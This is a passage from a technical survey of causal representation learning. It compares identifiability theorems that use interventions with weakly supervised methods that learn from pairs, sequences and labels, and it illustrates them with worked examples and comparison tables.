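In Example B, the spurious latents were $V_1$ and $V_2 - V_1$, which are independent in the undisturbed data. If a perfect intervention replaces $V_2$ with new standard normal noise $\tilde U_2$, the second spurious latent becomes $\tilde U_2 - V_1$, which has a correlation of −0.71 with the first. A causal model without arrows cannot produce this correlation. Adding an arrow does not help, because a perfect intervention on a latent can remove its dependence on its causes but cannot create one.

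Any change to the distribution of the noise $U_2$, such as a shift, leaves the spurious solution intact, because $U_2$ stays independent of $V_1$. The change is a soft intervention on $V_2$ in the true model but a perfect intervention on the second latent in the spurious one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give this as a reason for assuming perfect interventions.

Other soft interventions reveal more. After $V_2 := 0.5\,V_1 + U_2$, the second spurious latent equals $U_2 - 0.5\,V_1$, which is correlated with $V_1$, so the independent solution fails. But many other solutions survive. A latent $V_2 + cV_1$ follows the equation

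$$V_2 + cV_1 = (1 + c)\,V_1 + U_2$$

before the intervention and the same equation with $0.5 + c$ after it. This is an equally valid soft intervention for nearly every value of $c$.

When $c = -0.5$, the latent $V_2 - 0.5\,V_1$ depends on $V_1$ before the intervention but not after it, so the data look exactly as if someone had performed a perfect intervention on this latent. A method that assumes perfect interventions would therefore return the wrong latent and still fit the data perfectly. Establishing whether an intervention really cut a factor off from its causes requires information about the experiment beyond these data alone.

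### One intervention per factor

Two interventions on every factor may be hard to obtain. A more common design has one undisturbed dataset and one intervention per factor. The log-ratio between the intervened and undisturbed environments is then

$$\ln \frac{a(v_i)}{p(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)},$$

which depends on the causes of $V_i$ as well as on $V_i$ itself. If an intervention in Example B gives $V_1$ a mean of 1, the ratio is still $v_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}$, because $V_1$ has no causes. But if an intervention replaces $V_2$ with a standard normal variable, the ratio is $\tfrac{1}{2}v_1^2 - v_1 v_2$, so a classifier would compute a mixture of the factors.

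Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that this design is still enough for two factors, whatever the form of the mechanisms and the mixing function. The learner has to know which dataset is undisturbed, but not which intervention targeted which factor. Suppose first that a candidate model assigns the interventions correctly. The derivative argument shows that $V_1$ depends only on $Z_1$. For $V_2$, the proof uses the environment with a perfect intervention on $V_2$, where $V_2$ is independent of $V_1$ and $Z_2$ is independent of $Z_1$. For each fixed value of $Z_1$, the map from $Z_2$ to $V_2$ has to turn the density of $Z_2$ into that of $V_2$. Because both variables are one-dimensional, only two smooth invertible maps can do this, one increasing and one decreasing. The map therefore cannot vary with $Z_1$, so $V_2$ depends only on $Z_2$. The argument fails for soft interventions, because the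 densities then depend on $V_1$ and the map can change with it.

If the model swaps the interventions, it treats the one on $V_1$ as an intervention on $Z_2$ and the one on $V_2$ as an intervention on $Z_1$. The ratio $\rho = a(v_2)/p(v_2 \mid v_1)$ must then be a function of $Z_1$ alone. But in this model the intervention on $V_1$ does not affect $Z_1$, so it cannot change the distribution of $\rho$ either. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rule this out with a genericity condition, which requires some continuous function $\varphi$ for which

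$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{undisturbed}}[\varphi(\rho)] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\text{intervention on } V_1}[\varphi(\rho)].$$

In Example B, the logarithm works for $\varphi$. The mean of $\ln\rho$ is −0.5 in the undisturbed data and −1 when the intervention raises the mean of $V_1$ to 1. The condition would fail if the intervention made $V_1$ mostly positive without changing the distribution of its distance from zero, because the distribution of $\rho$ depends on $V_1$ only through this distance. Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that such coincidences require the mechanisms and interventions to be finely tuned to one another.

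### Unknown pairs and sparse score changes

For more than two factors, von Kügelgen and colleagues require two perfect interventions on each factor but no undisturbed data. The learner must know which pairs of environments share a target, for instance because both used the same apparatus at different settings. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* that, when each intervention has a single target, this knowledge is equivalent to knowing the targets themselves, apart from the arbitrary numbering of the factors.

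Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning*, add data collected without interventions, so the learner no longer has to know which two interventions target the same factor. They still need two sufficiently different perfect interventions per factor, but they do not assume faithfulness, which von Kügelgen and colleagues use to recover the graph.

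Their method uses score functions, the gradients of log-densities. The difference between the scores in two environments is the gradient of the log-ratio of the two densities, so it shows which factors the ratio depends on. The table gives these differences for Example B, where every intervention draws from a normal distribution with variance 1.

| Environments compared | Change in the score for $V_1$ | Change in the score for $V_2$ |
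|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed, and $V_1$ with mean 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Undisturbed, and $V_2$ with mean 0 | $v_2 - v_1$ | $v_1$ |
| $V_2$ with mean 0, and $V_2$ with mean 1 | 0 | −1 |

Two perfect interventions on the same factor differ only in that factor's entry. An intervention and the undisturbed data also differ in the entries of the factor's direct causes, which reveals the graph. In the second row, for example, the difference in the entry for $V_1$ shows that $V_1$ affects $V_2$.

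Wrong latents spread the changes over more entries. With the spurious latents $Z_1 = V_1$ and $Z_2 = V_2 - V_1$, the log-ratio in the last row depends on $Z_1 + Z_2$, so both entries change by −1. The algorithm therefore searches for the encoder that leaves the fewest non-zero entries while allowing perfect reconstruction. It doesn't have to estimate new scores for every candidate encoder, because multiplying the score difference of the data by the transposed Jacobian of the decoder gives the score difference of the latents, as Varici and colleagues show.

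### Restricting the mixing function or the factors

One perfect intervention per factor can be enough for any number of factors if the mixing function or the mechanisms have a simple form. Squires and colleagues assume both are linear. They compare precision matrices, the inverses of covariance matrices. For Gaussian variables with mean zero, the log-ratio of two densities is a quadratic function whose coefficients come from the difference of these matrices. The table shows this difference for three changes to Example B.

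| Change | Precision matrix after minus before | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| $V_1$ gets a variance of 4 | $\begin{pmatrix} -0.75 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ | 1 |
| New standard normal noise replaces $V_2$ | $\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ | 2 |
| $U_2$ gets a variance of 4 | $\begin{pmatrix} -0.75 & 0.75 \\ 0.75 & -0.75 \end{pmatrix}$ | 1 |

Squires and colleagues prove that the rank is 1 if the target has no causes and 2 otherwise. Linear mixing changes the entries but not the rank, so the learner can compute the rank from the observed data. Their algorithm first finds the interventions with rank 1, removes the corresponding directions from the data and repeats the search among the remaining interventions. The learner can also use the ranks to determine the number of factors, which environment is undisturbed and which environments share a target.

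The last row of the table is an exception, but the method's assumptions exclude it. Changing the variance of $U_2$ gives a matrix of rank 1, so the method would wrongly identify $V_2 - V_1$ as a factor without causes. This problem arises only for soft interventions that change a factor's noise without changing how strongly its causes affect it.

Squires and colleagues also prove that one intervention per factor is necessary in the worst case. With $d$ factors and fewer than $d$ single-factor interventions, some models always remain that the data cannot distinguish. When the factors are observed directly, recovering the graph alone can take $d - 1$ interventions, only one fewer. Some sets of targets are more informative than others. In a two-factor model, intervening only on the effect reveals the direction of the arrow, but preliminary calculations suggest that it does not determine how strongly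 the cause influences the effect, or the mixing function.

Later results relax one of the two linearity assumptions. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) allows a nonlinear mixing function but keeps linear Gaussian factors. Every log-ratio is therefore still quadratic in the factors, which restricts how an alternative model can transform them. Varici and colleagues keep linear mixing but allow almost any causal mechanisms. One perfect intervention per factor is enough in both cases.

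*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) uses supports instead of densities. Its interventions set a factor to a constant, so the factor no longer has a density and the ratio argument does not apply. The paper assumes a polynomial mixing function, so fitting a polynomial autoencoder to undisturbed data already recovers the factors up to a linear transformation. For Example B, a candidate latent then has the form $\alpha V_1 + \beta V_2$, ignoring constants. Under $do(V_2 = 5)$, $V_1$ still varies, so requiring the latent to be constant in this environment forces $\alpha$ to be 0.

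One constant is not enough if the mixing function can take any form. The latent

$$V_2 + 0.5 \sin(V_2 - 5)\sin(V_1)$$

equals 5 whenever $V_2 = 5$ but depends on $V_1$ at most other values. Ahuja and colleagues therefore extend their result to other mixing functions by setting each factor to several values. While one factor is fixed, the others must cover the same range of combinations as in the undisturbed data. According to Varici and colleagues, the number of interventions needed for a general mixing function is combinatorial. Ahuja and colleagues also cover soft interventions, but only for bounded factors with an independence condition on their supports.

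### Soft interventions

Zhang, Squires and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions*, also start from polynomial mixing. They show that soft interventions can even leave the direction of an arrow undetermined. Their example is Example B with one environment that shifts $V_1$ by 1 and another that shifts $V_2$ by 1. Consider the latents

$$Z_1 = V_2, \qquad Z_2 = V_2 - V_1,$$

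with an arrow from $Z_2$ to $Z_1$. Shifting $V_1$ also raises $V_2$ by 1, so $Z_1$ rises while $Z_2$ stays the same. In the alternative model, this is a shift of the effect. Shifting $V_2$ raises both latents, as if someone had shifted the cause. The alternative model therefore explains all three datasets with the roles of cause and effect reversed.

To exclude such cases, Zhang and colleagues assume that no linear combination with certain other factors can hide an intervention's effect on its target or on the most upstream variables that the target directly affects. The assumption fails for the shifts above, because $V_2 - V_1$ does not change when an intervention shifts $V_1$. It holds if, for example, $V_2$ depends on $V_1^2$ and the intervention changes the variance of $V_1$, because the mean of $V_2 + cV_1$ then changes for every value of $c$.

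Under this assumption, at least one soft intervention per factor reveals which factors are upstream of which others, and which interventions share a target. Recovering the direct arrows requires a further assumption. Suppose $V_1$ affects $V_2$ and both affect $V_3$, but only through $(V_1 + V_2)^2$. If a model uses $V_1 + V_2$ as its second latent, the arrow from $V_1$ to $V_3$ becomes unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues assume that such cases do not occur and prove that the whole graph is then identifiable.

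The individual factors still cannot be recovered with soft interventions, because adding $V_1$ to $V_2$ always gives another valid model. Zhang and colleagues point this out, although Varıcı and colleagues credit them with full recovery of the factors in a comparison table.

Jin and Syrgkanis allow general mixing functions and mechanisms. According to Varici and colleagues, this approach requires two soft interventions on each factor, in known pairs, and recovers the full graph but each factor only up to its surrounding parents. Varici and colleagues get the same result with one soft intervention per factor if the mixing is linear and the mechanisms are sufficiently nonlinear.

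### Several unknown targets at once

Real changes often affect more than one factor. Ng and colleagues consider "general environments", in which interventions can be soft or perfect and can have one or several targets, all unknown. They allow any smooth, invertible mixing function but assume that each factor is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. In a second version of the theorem, the size of the noise may depend on those causes.

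Their proof finds the last factors in the causal order first. Suppose $V_2 := V_1^2 + U_2$, with standard normal $V_1$ and $U_2$. The log-density of the factors, apart from a constant, is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}v_1^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(v_2 - v_1^2)^2.$$

Its second derivative with respect to $v_2$ is −1 everywhere, because $V_2$ appears only in its own mechanism. The second derivative with respect to $v_1$ is $2v_2 - 6v_1^2 - 1$, which varies because $V_1$ also appears in the mechanism of $V_2$. The algorithm detects this difference from the third derivatives and identifies $V_2$ as a factor that affects no others. It then records the direct causes of $V_2$ and repeats the search among the remaining factors. The method cannot handle Example B if the mechanisms stay linear in every environment, because both second derivatives are then constant.

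This recovers the full graph and each factor up to its surrounding parents, but requires many environments. Let $E$ be the number of edges in the undirected graph that joins each factor to its direct causes and joins any two causes of the same factor. Let $T$ be the number of triangles in this graph and $S$ the number of factors that affect no others. For $n$ factors, the minimum number of environments is

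$$3n + 3E + T - 2S + 1.$$

In the earlier weather example, altitude affects temperature and pressure, which both affect density. This gives $n = 4$, $E = 5$, $T = 2$ and $S = 1$, so the learner needs at least 28 environments. The design of Varıcı and colleagues needs nine environments for the same four factors and recovers each factor separately, but eight of the nine must each contain a perfect intervention on a single factor.

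The environments must also differ in enough independent ways. Collecting 28 datasets does not help if the same mechanism changes in the same way each time.

More recently, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, proved that a logarithmic number of environments can be enough when each intervention changes several unknown factors. The lower bound of Squires and colleagues still holds, because it applies to interventions on one factor at a time. Counting shows why changing several factors at once can be more efficient. Each factor can be changed or unchanged in each of ten environments, which gives 1,023 patterns with at least one change, so ten environments could in principle give more than a thousand factors their own pattern. Lee and colleagues recover the causal graph, the factors, the mixing matrix and the intervention targets without requiring the experimenter to design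 the targets carefully in advance.

### Comparison of the theorems

The next table summarises the main assumptions. "Full" recovery means recovering the graph and each factor up to permutation and elementwise transformation. All the theorems also require non-degeneracy conditions.

| Result | Causal mechanisms | Mixing function | Environments | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | Undisturbed, plus one perfect intervention per factor | Full |
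| Varici and colleagues | General | Linear | Undisturbed, plus one perfect intervention per factor | Full |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear Gaussian | General | Undisturbed, plus one perfect intervention per factor | Full |
| Ahuja and colleagues | General | Polynomial | Undisturbed, plus one intervention per factor that sets it to a constant | Full |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues, two factors | General | General | Undisturbed, plus one perfect intervention per factor | Full |
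| Von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number of factors | General | General | Two perfect interventions per factor, in known pairs | Full |
| Varıcı and colleagues | General | General | Undisturbed, plus two perfect interventions per factor, in unknown pairs | Full |
| Zhang and colleagues | General, but typically nonlinear | Polynomial | Undisturbed, plus at least one soft intervention per factor | Graph and targets |
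| Jin and Syrgkanis | General | General | Two soft interventions per factor, in known pairs | Graph; factors up to surrounding parents |
| Ng and colleagues | Nonlinear with Gaussian noise | General | Many varied environments with unknown targets | Graph; factors up to surrounding parents |

### Predicting combined interventions

Some predictions do not require knowing the factors. Suppose one environment contains an intervention on $V_1$, another contains an intervention on $V_2$, and we want to predict the effect of doing both. Yi and colleagues show that if the two interventions share no target, the log-ratio of the combined environment's density to the undisturbed environment's density is the sum of the two separate log-ratios. We can compute this sum for each observation $x$ from the observed densities, so any model that fits the three datasets perfectly gives the same prediction for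 the combination. Varici and colleagues derive a similar rule for scores.

In Example B, the spurious and true models therefore make the same predictions about combinations of interventions that they both fit, even though their latents differ. Zhang and colleagues can likewise predict the effects of new combinations of soft interventions without recovering each factor separately. Disentanglement matters for other questions, such as the effect of setting the temperature alone when no environment contained an intervention on it.

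### What the guarantees require

A perfect fit is evidence for the recovered factors only if the assumptions about the interventions are true. Suppose two environments are meant to differ only in $V_1$, but the means of two independent standard normal factors, $V_1$ and $V_2$, both rise from 0 to 1 between them. The log-ratio of their densities is $v_1 + v_2 - 1$. A model with the latents $V_1 + V_2$ and $V_1 - V_2$ fits both environments as an intervention on the sum alone, since the difference keeps its distribution. Methods based on independence find this same mixture when the factors are correlated. Interventions can remove the ambiguity left by correlation, but only if the experimenter has reasons other than the fit to believe that each one changed a single factor.

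Not knowing the number of factors is a smaller problem. For models with more than two factors, von Kügelgen et al. assume that the learner knows the number, but Squires et al. and Zhang et al. show that the learner can recover it under their restrictions on the mixing function.

Nearly all these theorems also require a noiseless, invertible mixing function. If the observation is noisy, several factor values could have produced it, and the density ratio becomes an average over them:

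$$\frac{p_a(x)}{p_b(x)} = \mathbb{E}_b\left[\frac{a(V_i)}{b(V_i)} \,\Big|\, x\right].$$

This average can depend on the other factors, because they help to predict $V_i$ when the picture is unclear. For example, a blurred thermometer reading would be easier to interpret if the altitude were visible. Yi and colleagues allow some kinds of noise, as long as all candidate models share the same noise process and two different noiseless distributions can never produce the same noisy one.

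Identifiability also assumes that the learner knows every distribution exactly, as it would with infinite data. Density ratios are hard to estimate where one environment has few observations, and third derivatives are harder still. Finite samples leave considerable room for error even in the linear case. Squires and colleagues tested their method on 500 random models at each sample size, with five factors and ten observed variables, and the errors fell as the sample grew from 2,500 to 250,000 observations. For models based on gene measurements, where the coefficients were smaller, they used between one million and 100 million simulated observations. Lee and colleagues give explicit finite-sample guarantees, but their result recovers a mixing matrix, so it doesn't cover the unknown nonlinear functions that produce images.

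## Learning from pairs, sequences and labels

Few people who collect images or recordings have a separate dataset for every intervention. They may instead have two photographs of the same scene, a video with a log of what a robot did, or labels for some of the factors. All of these contain information that unrelated observations lack.

### Pairs that share some factors

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) studies pairs of images that differ in $k$ of their $d$ factors. For example, one joint of a robot arm may move between two neighbouring video frames while the others stay still. Nobody records which factors changed. The model draws $d$ independent factors for the first image, keeps a random subset $S$ of them for the second, and redraws the other $k$.

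Pairs rule out mixtures that single images allow, such as rotations of independent normal factors. When only one factor changes between two images, several rotated latents usually change, so the rotated model does not fit the pairs. Locatello and colleagues prove that every model that fits the distribution of pairs recovers the factors up to permutation and elementwise transformation. The learner has to know $k$, and for every factor $i$, the shared sets $S$ and $S'$ of two random pairs must sometimes have only that factor in common:

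$$P(S \cap S' = \{i\}) > 0.$$

Two sets of $d-k$ factors always have at least $d-2k$ in common, so this condition requires $k \geq (d-1)/2$. With seven factors, at least three must change. The requirement seems stricter than necessary, because comparing more than two pairs can also isolate a factor, and in practice the method worked better when fewer factors changed.

That method, Ada-GVAE, does not need to know $k$. For each pair, it does the following:

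1. It encodes both images, which gives two normal distributions for each latent.
2. It computes the KL divergence $\delta_i$ between the two distributions of each latent $i$.
3. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergence, $\tau = \tfrac{1}{2}(\max_i \delta_i + \min_i \delta_i)$.
4. If $\delta_i < \tau$, it treats the latent as shared and gives both images the average of the two means and of the two variances.
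5. It decodes both images and trains on the usual VAE objective.

After averaging, a shared latent has the same distribution for both images, so the decoder can only get the differences between them from the remaining latents. Locatello and colleagues say the threshold always gives the right number of changes if the encoder is disentangled, but the changes must also be similar in size. If the divergences are 0, 0, 1 and 4, the threshold is 2, and the method averages away the smaller of the two real changes.

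"Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises" compared 6,000 models trained on pairs with 9,000 trained without supervision, on five datasets. Ada-GVAE consistently did better than the unsupervised methods. Good models could also be selected by their reconstruction error on pairs, without labels. An older method that has to be given the factors that changed did worse than usual when it was given only one of several.

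The theorem still assumes independent factors, but in Träuble and colleagues' experiments, training on pairs often gave perfect scores on correlated data, which suggests that the method tolerates correlation.

### What match pairing guarantees

Shu and colleagues do not assume independence, but in their approach, which they call match pairing, the learner has to know which factors the two images share. Match pairing can be easier than labelling because people can find photographs of different people wearing the same glasses without defining each style of glasses.

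They prove that a model that fits the distribution of such pairs is consistent with the shared factors, so fixing the corresponding latents fixes those factors. The latents need not be restricted to those factors, so changing the glasses latent may also change the hair. Pairs in which only the glasses differ guarantee that changing the glasses latent changes only the glasses, but the glasses may still change when that latent is fixed. The rules for combining the two properties imply that either kind of pair gives full disentanglement if it covers every factor separately, though pairs that change one factor also need a suitably connected support.

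Different kinds of pairs can be combined. If size and shape change in some pairs, and shape and colour change in others, training on both kinds should restrict the shape latent to shape. Shu and colleagues tested six such combinations on Shapes3D, and five gave the predicted result. They traced the exception to a training run that failed to fit the data.

### The same scene before and after an intervention

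When factors affect one another, changing one can change others. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses pairs that show the same system before and after a perfect intervention on one unknown factor. The noise terms of all the other factors stay the same. The table shows what happens to one object from Example B with $U_2 = 0.5$.

| | $V_1$ | $V_2$ | $V_2 - V_1$ |
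|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| After setting $V_1$ to 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| After setting $V_2$ to −0.2 | 1 | −0.2 | −1.2 |

Setting $V_1$ changes both factors but not $V_2 - V_1$. A method that looks for latents that change one at a time will therefore favor $V_1$ and $V_2 - V_1$, the spurious solution based on the noise terms. These latents also identify the target of every intervention correctly. They can be told apart from the true factors because a perfect intervention gives its target a new value that is independent of all earlier values. After an intervention on $V_2$, the new $V_2$ is independent of $V_1$, but the new $V_2 - V_1$ is not.

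Brehmer and colleagues prove that the factors and the causal graph are identifiable from such pairs, provided that the factors are real-valued and the data include interventions on each of them. The proof begins by sorting the pairs by target. With $n$ factors, the pairs that share a target lie on a surface of dimension $n+1$, because the first image has $n$ free values and the intervention adds one. Different targets give different surfaces, so the learner can sort the pairs without labels. The rest of the proof resembles the argument for two factors in the previous section. Since the new value is independent of the old ones, the map from the new value to its latent cannot depend on the old ones.

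When the graph and the factors were learned together, training often got stuck on a wrong graph. Brehmer and colleagues avoided this with a model that encodes images as noise terms, infers the intervention's target from the noise term that changes, and learns a function from the noise terms to the factors. The graph can be extracted afterwards. They used the feature-importance score to compare the model with a similar one that assumes independent factors.

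| Data | Causal model | Model with independent factors | Accuracy in finding the target, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two simulated factors | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| Rendered objects and lights | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Robot arm pressing connected light switches | 0.97 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

The second model found the targets equally well but mixed the factors, as one would expect if it had learned the noise terms. The causal model worked reliably with up to about ten factors. It had difficulty when the lights could only be on or off, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

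### Why such pairs are hard to obtain

Von Kügelgen and colleagues call these pairs counterfactual because the second image shows what the object in the first would have looked like if one thing had been different. Datasets from separate interventions contain different objects with different noise, and no amount of such data can replace the pairs.

Comparing Example B with a second model shows why. In the second model, $V_2 := V_1 + U_2$ when $V_1$ is positive and $V_2 := V_1 - U_2$ otherwise. Since $U_2$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, the two models give the same distribution for the undisturbed system and for every intervention. But suppose an object has $V_1 = 1$ and $V_2 = 1.5$, and we set $V_1$ to −1. $V_2$ becomes −0.5 in Example B and −1.5 in the second model, so the models can be distinguished only by observing the same object before and after the intervention.

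A simulator can produce such a pair by running twice with the same random numbers. In the real world, nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient at the same moment. Photographs taken just before and just after an intervention approximate such a pair if the effects appear quickly and nothing else changes in between. If $U_2$ also takes a new value in that time, $V_2 - V_1$ changes even when the intervention sets only $V_1$, and the pair no longer shows which factor was the target. Brehmer and colleagues concede that real sequences are unlikely to fit their assumptions exactly and that whether the approximation is useful still has to be tested.

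Match pairs can be collected without recreating past conditions. For example, a photographer can pair photos of two people who wear the same glasses, even if they have nothing else in common.

### Sequences with known targets

The noise does not have to stay fixed across a sequence if the learner models how each frame depends on the one before. In *CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022), the learner sees a series of images and knows which factors were intervened on at each step, but not the values they were set to. A robot's log of its own actions could supply this information. The interventions may be perfect or soft and may target several factors at once.

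CITRIS assumes that factors affect one another only from one step to the next. In a version of Example B that unfolds over time, setting $V_1$ now would change $V_2$ only in the next frame. Within a single step, an intervention therefore changes only its targets, and the factors are independent given the previous frame and the interventions. The assumption fails if the camera is too slow, for instance when a robot presses a switch and the lamp lights up before the next frame.

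The model assigns each latent to one factor or to a group for everything else. It predicts a factor's latents from the previous frame and from whether that factor was an intervention target, but not from whether other factors were. A factor may have several latents, which suits positions and rotations.

The method recovers only the part of a factor that the interventions change. In an example from Lippe and colleagues, a ball rolls around inside one of two boxes, and an intervention moves it to the same place in the other box. The model can learn which box the ball is in, but it puts the position within the box into the remaining group, because no intervention ties that position to a particular factor. Lippe and colleagues call the recoverable part the minimal causal variable and prove that the model isolates it for each factor, provided that no target completely determines another.

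In tests on rendered scenes of a teapot whose position, rotation, colour and lighting strongly influenced one another over time, CITRIS's latents explained 96% of the variance of their own factors and, on average, at most 2% of the variance of any other factor. For a baseline that received the same targets but did not tie each group of latents to one of them, the figures were 78% and 21%. Knowing the targets was therefore not enough to separate the factors this well. CITRIS has since failed on data from a physical system, as the next section describes.

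### Unknown targets and sparse mechanisms

BISCUIT, a 2023 method for videos of interactive systems, does not require known intervention targets. According to *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, it observes the agent's action and assumes that each factor has an unknown binary variable indicating whether the agent is interacting with it. A small network predicts these variables from the action and the previous frame. The factors are identifiable if each has a distinct pattern of interactions, which takes at least $\lfloor \log_2 n \rfloor + 2$ actions for $n$ factors, or five actions for ten factors and eight for a hundred. The number grows slowly because each additional action doubles the number of possible on-off patterns.

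Lachapelle and colleagues use a related principle they call mechanism sparsity. The learner observes actions, a sequence, or both, and looks for the model with the fewest arrows from actions to factors and from past factors to present ones. As in CITRIS, factors do not affect each other within a time step. An action can represent a perfect or soft intervention with unknown targets.

Their theory predicts which factors will remain mixed. Let $A(i)$ be the set of actions that affect factor $i$. Using the actions alone, the latent for factor $i$ can also depend on factor $j$ only if

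$$A(i) \subseteq A(j),$$

so every action that affects $i$ must affect $j$ too. The reason is the same as in the density-ratio argument. The ratio between the densities with and without an action depends only on the factors that the action affects, so those factors can depend only on the latents that it affects. Each further action narrows down the candidates. Full disentanglement therefore follows if, for each factor, the actions that affect it have no other target in common:

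$$\bigcap_{\ell \in A(i)} T(\ell) = \{i\},$$

where $T(\ell)$ is the set of factors that action $\ell$ affects. Nobody has to change one factor at a time. With three factors, it is enough to have one action that affects factors 1 and 2, one that affects 1 and 3, and one that affects 2 and 3.

Arrows over time can rule out further mixtures. They are enough to recover every factor, even without actions, if each factor depends on its own past and no two factors influence each other in both directions. Lachapelle and colleagues give the example of a tree, a robot and a ball. The robot can push the ball, and both can bump into the tree. These influences run one way, so all three positions are recoverable. If the robot also follows the ball, the two influence each other, and their positions may stay mixed.

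These results require the influences to be strong and varied enough. Without that condition, a preference for sparsity can select the wrong factors. Suppose each of two factors keeps half its value from one step to the next and adds 0.3 times the other's value, plus independent normal noise of equal variance. The true graph has four arrows. But the sum of the factors depends only on its own past, with coefficient 0.8, and so does their difference, with coefficient 0.2. A model that uses the sum and difference as its factors therefore fits the data perfectly with only two arrows.

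### Two factors that always change together

A ball on a field has horizontal position $G_1$ and vertical position $G_2$, and a lamp has brightness $G_3$. In the undisturbed data, all three are independent standard normals with no dependence over time. A kick raises the variance of both of the ball's coordinates to 4. A dimmer switch raises the lamp's mean brightness to 1.

The log-ratio between the data with a kick and the undisturbed data is

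$$\tfrac{3}{8}\,(g_1^2 + g_2^2) - 2\ln 2,$$

which depends only on the ball's distance from the centre. Now consider the latents

$$Z_1 = \frac{G_1 + G_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad Z_2 = \frac{G_1 - G_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad Z_3 = G_3.$$

They are independent standard normals in the undisturbed data, and a kick gives $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ a variance of 4. They therefore fit all three datasets as well as the true factors do, with the same number of arrows. The same is true of a rotation of $G_1$ and $G_2$ by any other angle. The lamp's brightness can't be part of such a mixture, because the log-ratio for the dimmer is $g_3 - \tfrac{1}{2}$ and has to depend on a single latent. The learner therefore recovers the lamp's brightness, and it recovers the ball's position as a block of two latents, but not the ball's individual coordinates.

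The rule for mixtures gives the same answer. The kick is the only action that affects $G_1$ or $G_2$, and it affects both, so each may appear in the other's latent. More kicks of the same kind would not separate them. If we add a gust of wind that changes only the horizontal position, the latent for $G_1$ no longer depends on $G_2$, but the rule still allows the latent for $G_2$ to depend on $G_1$. If we also add an action that changes $G_2$ and the lamp, but not $G_1$, all three are separated.

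Lippe and colleagues prove a similar limit for CITRIS. If two factors are targeted only together, or never targeted, the method cannot separate them in some systems, even though it is given the intervention targets. The condition on shared sets in Locatello and colleagues' theorem also excludes such cases, because two factors that always change together are also always shared together.

### Labels

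Labels are the most direct way to tell a model what the factors are. CausalVAE (2021) trains on images with labels for each concept and has a layer that turns independent noise terms into causally related latents through linear equations. *FlexCausal* describes several successors. SCM-VAE (2022) uses a fixed causal graph with additive noise, DEAR (2022) combines a causal model of the latents with adversarial training, and ICM-VAE (2024) allows more flexible nonlinear mechanisms.

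FlexCausal gives each concept a block of several latents. A block equals a learned function of its parents' blocks plus noise, which can have almost any distribution. The user supplies the causal graph. The labels enter through the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \|h_k(z_k) - u_k\|^2\right],$$

where $u_k$ is the label for concept $k$ and $h_k$ is a linear function that predicts it from block $z_k$. On photographs of celebrities, this loss has a weight of 3,000, compared with 0.1 for the KL term and between 1 and 10 for the consistency terms. The weights are not directly comparable, because the terms are on different scales.

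Every version of FlexCausal in the experiments uses labels, so the experiments do not measure how much the labels contribute. On a synthetic dataset of coloured filters and their shadows, the full model scored 98.9 on a measure of correlation between the latents and the true concepts. Removing the flexible noise distribution lowered the score to 91.9, removing the consistency loss lowered it to 97.4, and removing the correlations within blocks lowered it to 98.2. CausalVAE, which also uses labels, scored 95.6. On the celebrity photographs, FlexCausal scored 60.3 and CausalVAE 57.7 for one set of concepts, and they scored 41.6 and 41.8 for the other.

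The labels probably account for most of the match between latents and concepts, since the score stays above 90 when any one of the other components is removed. But the supervised loss only requires each block to contain its own concept. A block that also contained other concepts would satisfy the loss equally well, so the rest of the model has to keep them out. The correlation between blocks and concepts doesn't directly test whether it does.

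Labels also do not solve the problem of missing combinations. If the printer in Example A makes no faults, the labels for shape and colour are identical, so a colour block that contains only the shape predicts the colour label perfectly.

Labels also do not show the direction of an effect. All three causal models that fit the data in Example B would still fit if $V_1$ and $V_2$ were labelled. FlexCausal gets the directions from a graph the user supplies. For the celebrity photographs, that graph includes arrows from smiling to an open mouth and from age to baldness. If an arrow is wrong, an edited photograph will change in the wrong way, no matter how well the latents match their labels.

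### What takes the place of independence

The routes differ mainly in how much somebody has to know about the factors before training.

| Route | What the learner observes | Main assumption | What it can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locatello and colleagues | Pairs with unknown changes | Independent factors, only some of which change | Each factor |
| Shu and colleagues | Pairs with known shared factors | Correct knowledge of what each pair shares | Each factor, if the pairs cover them all |
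| Brehmer and colleagues | The same system before and after an intervention | A perfect intervention on at most one factor, with the noise unchanged | Each factor and the graph |
| CITRIS | A sequence with known targets | Correct targets and no effects within a step | The part of each factor that interventions change |
| Lachapelle and colleagues | A sequence, actions or both | Few, sufficiently varied influences and no effects within a step | Each factor or blocks of factors |
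| FlexCausal | Images with labels | Correct labels and a correct graph | The labelled concepts |

Known targets and labels require a list of factors, so somebody must already have decided what the latents should represent. Relying on sparse changes requires less prior knowledge, but the factors a method finds then depend on which changes occur. Suppose one player always kicks the ball along one diagonal of the field and another always kicks it along the other. Each kick changes both the horizontal and the vertical position, but it changes only one coordinate if position is measured along the diagonals. A method that looks for sparse changes will therefore choose the diagonals as the factors.

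## Experimental tests of recovery

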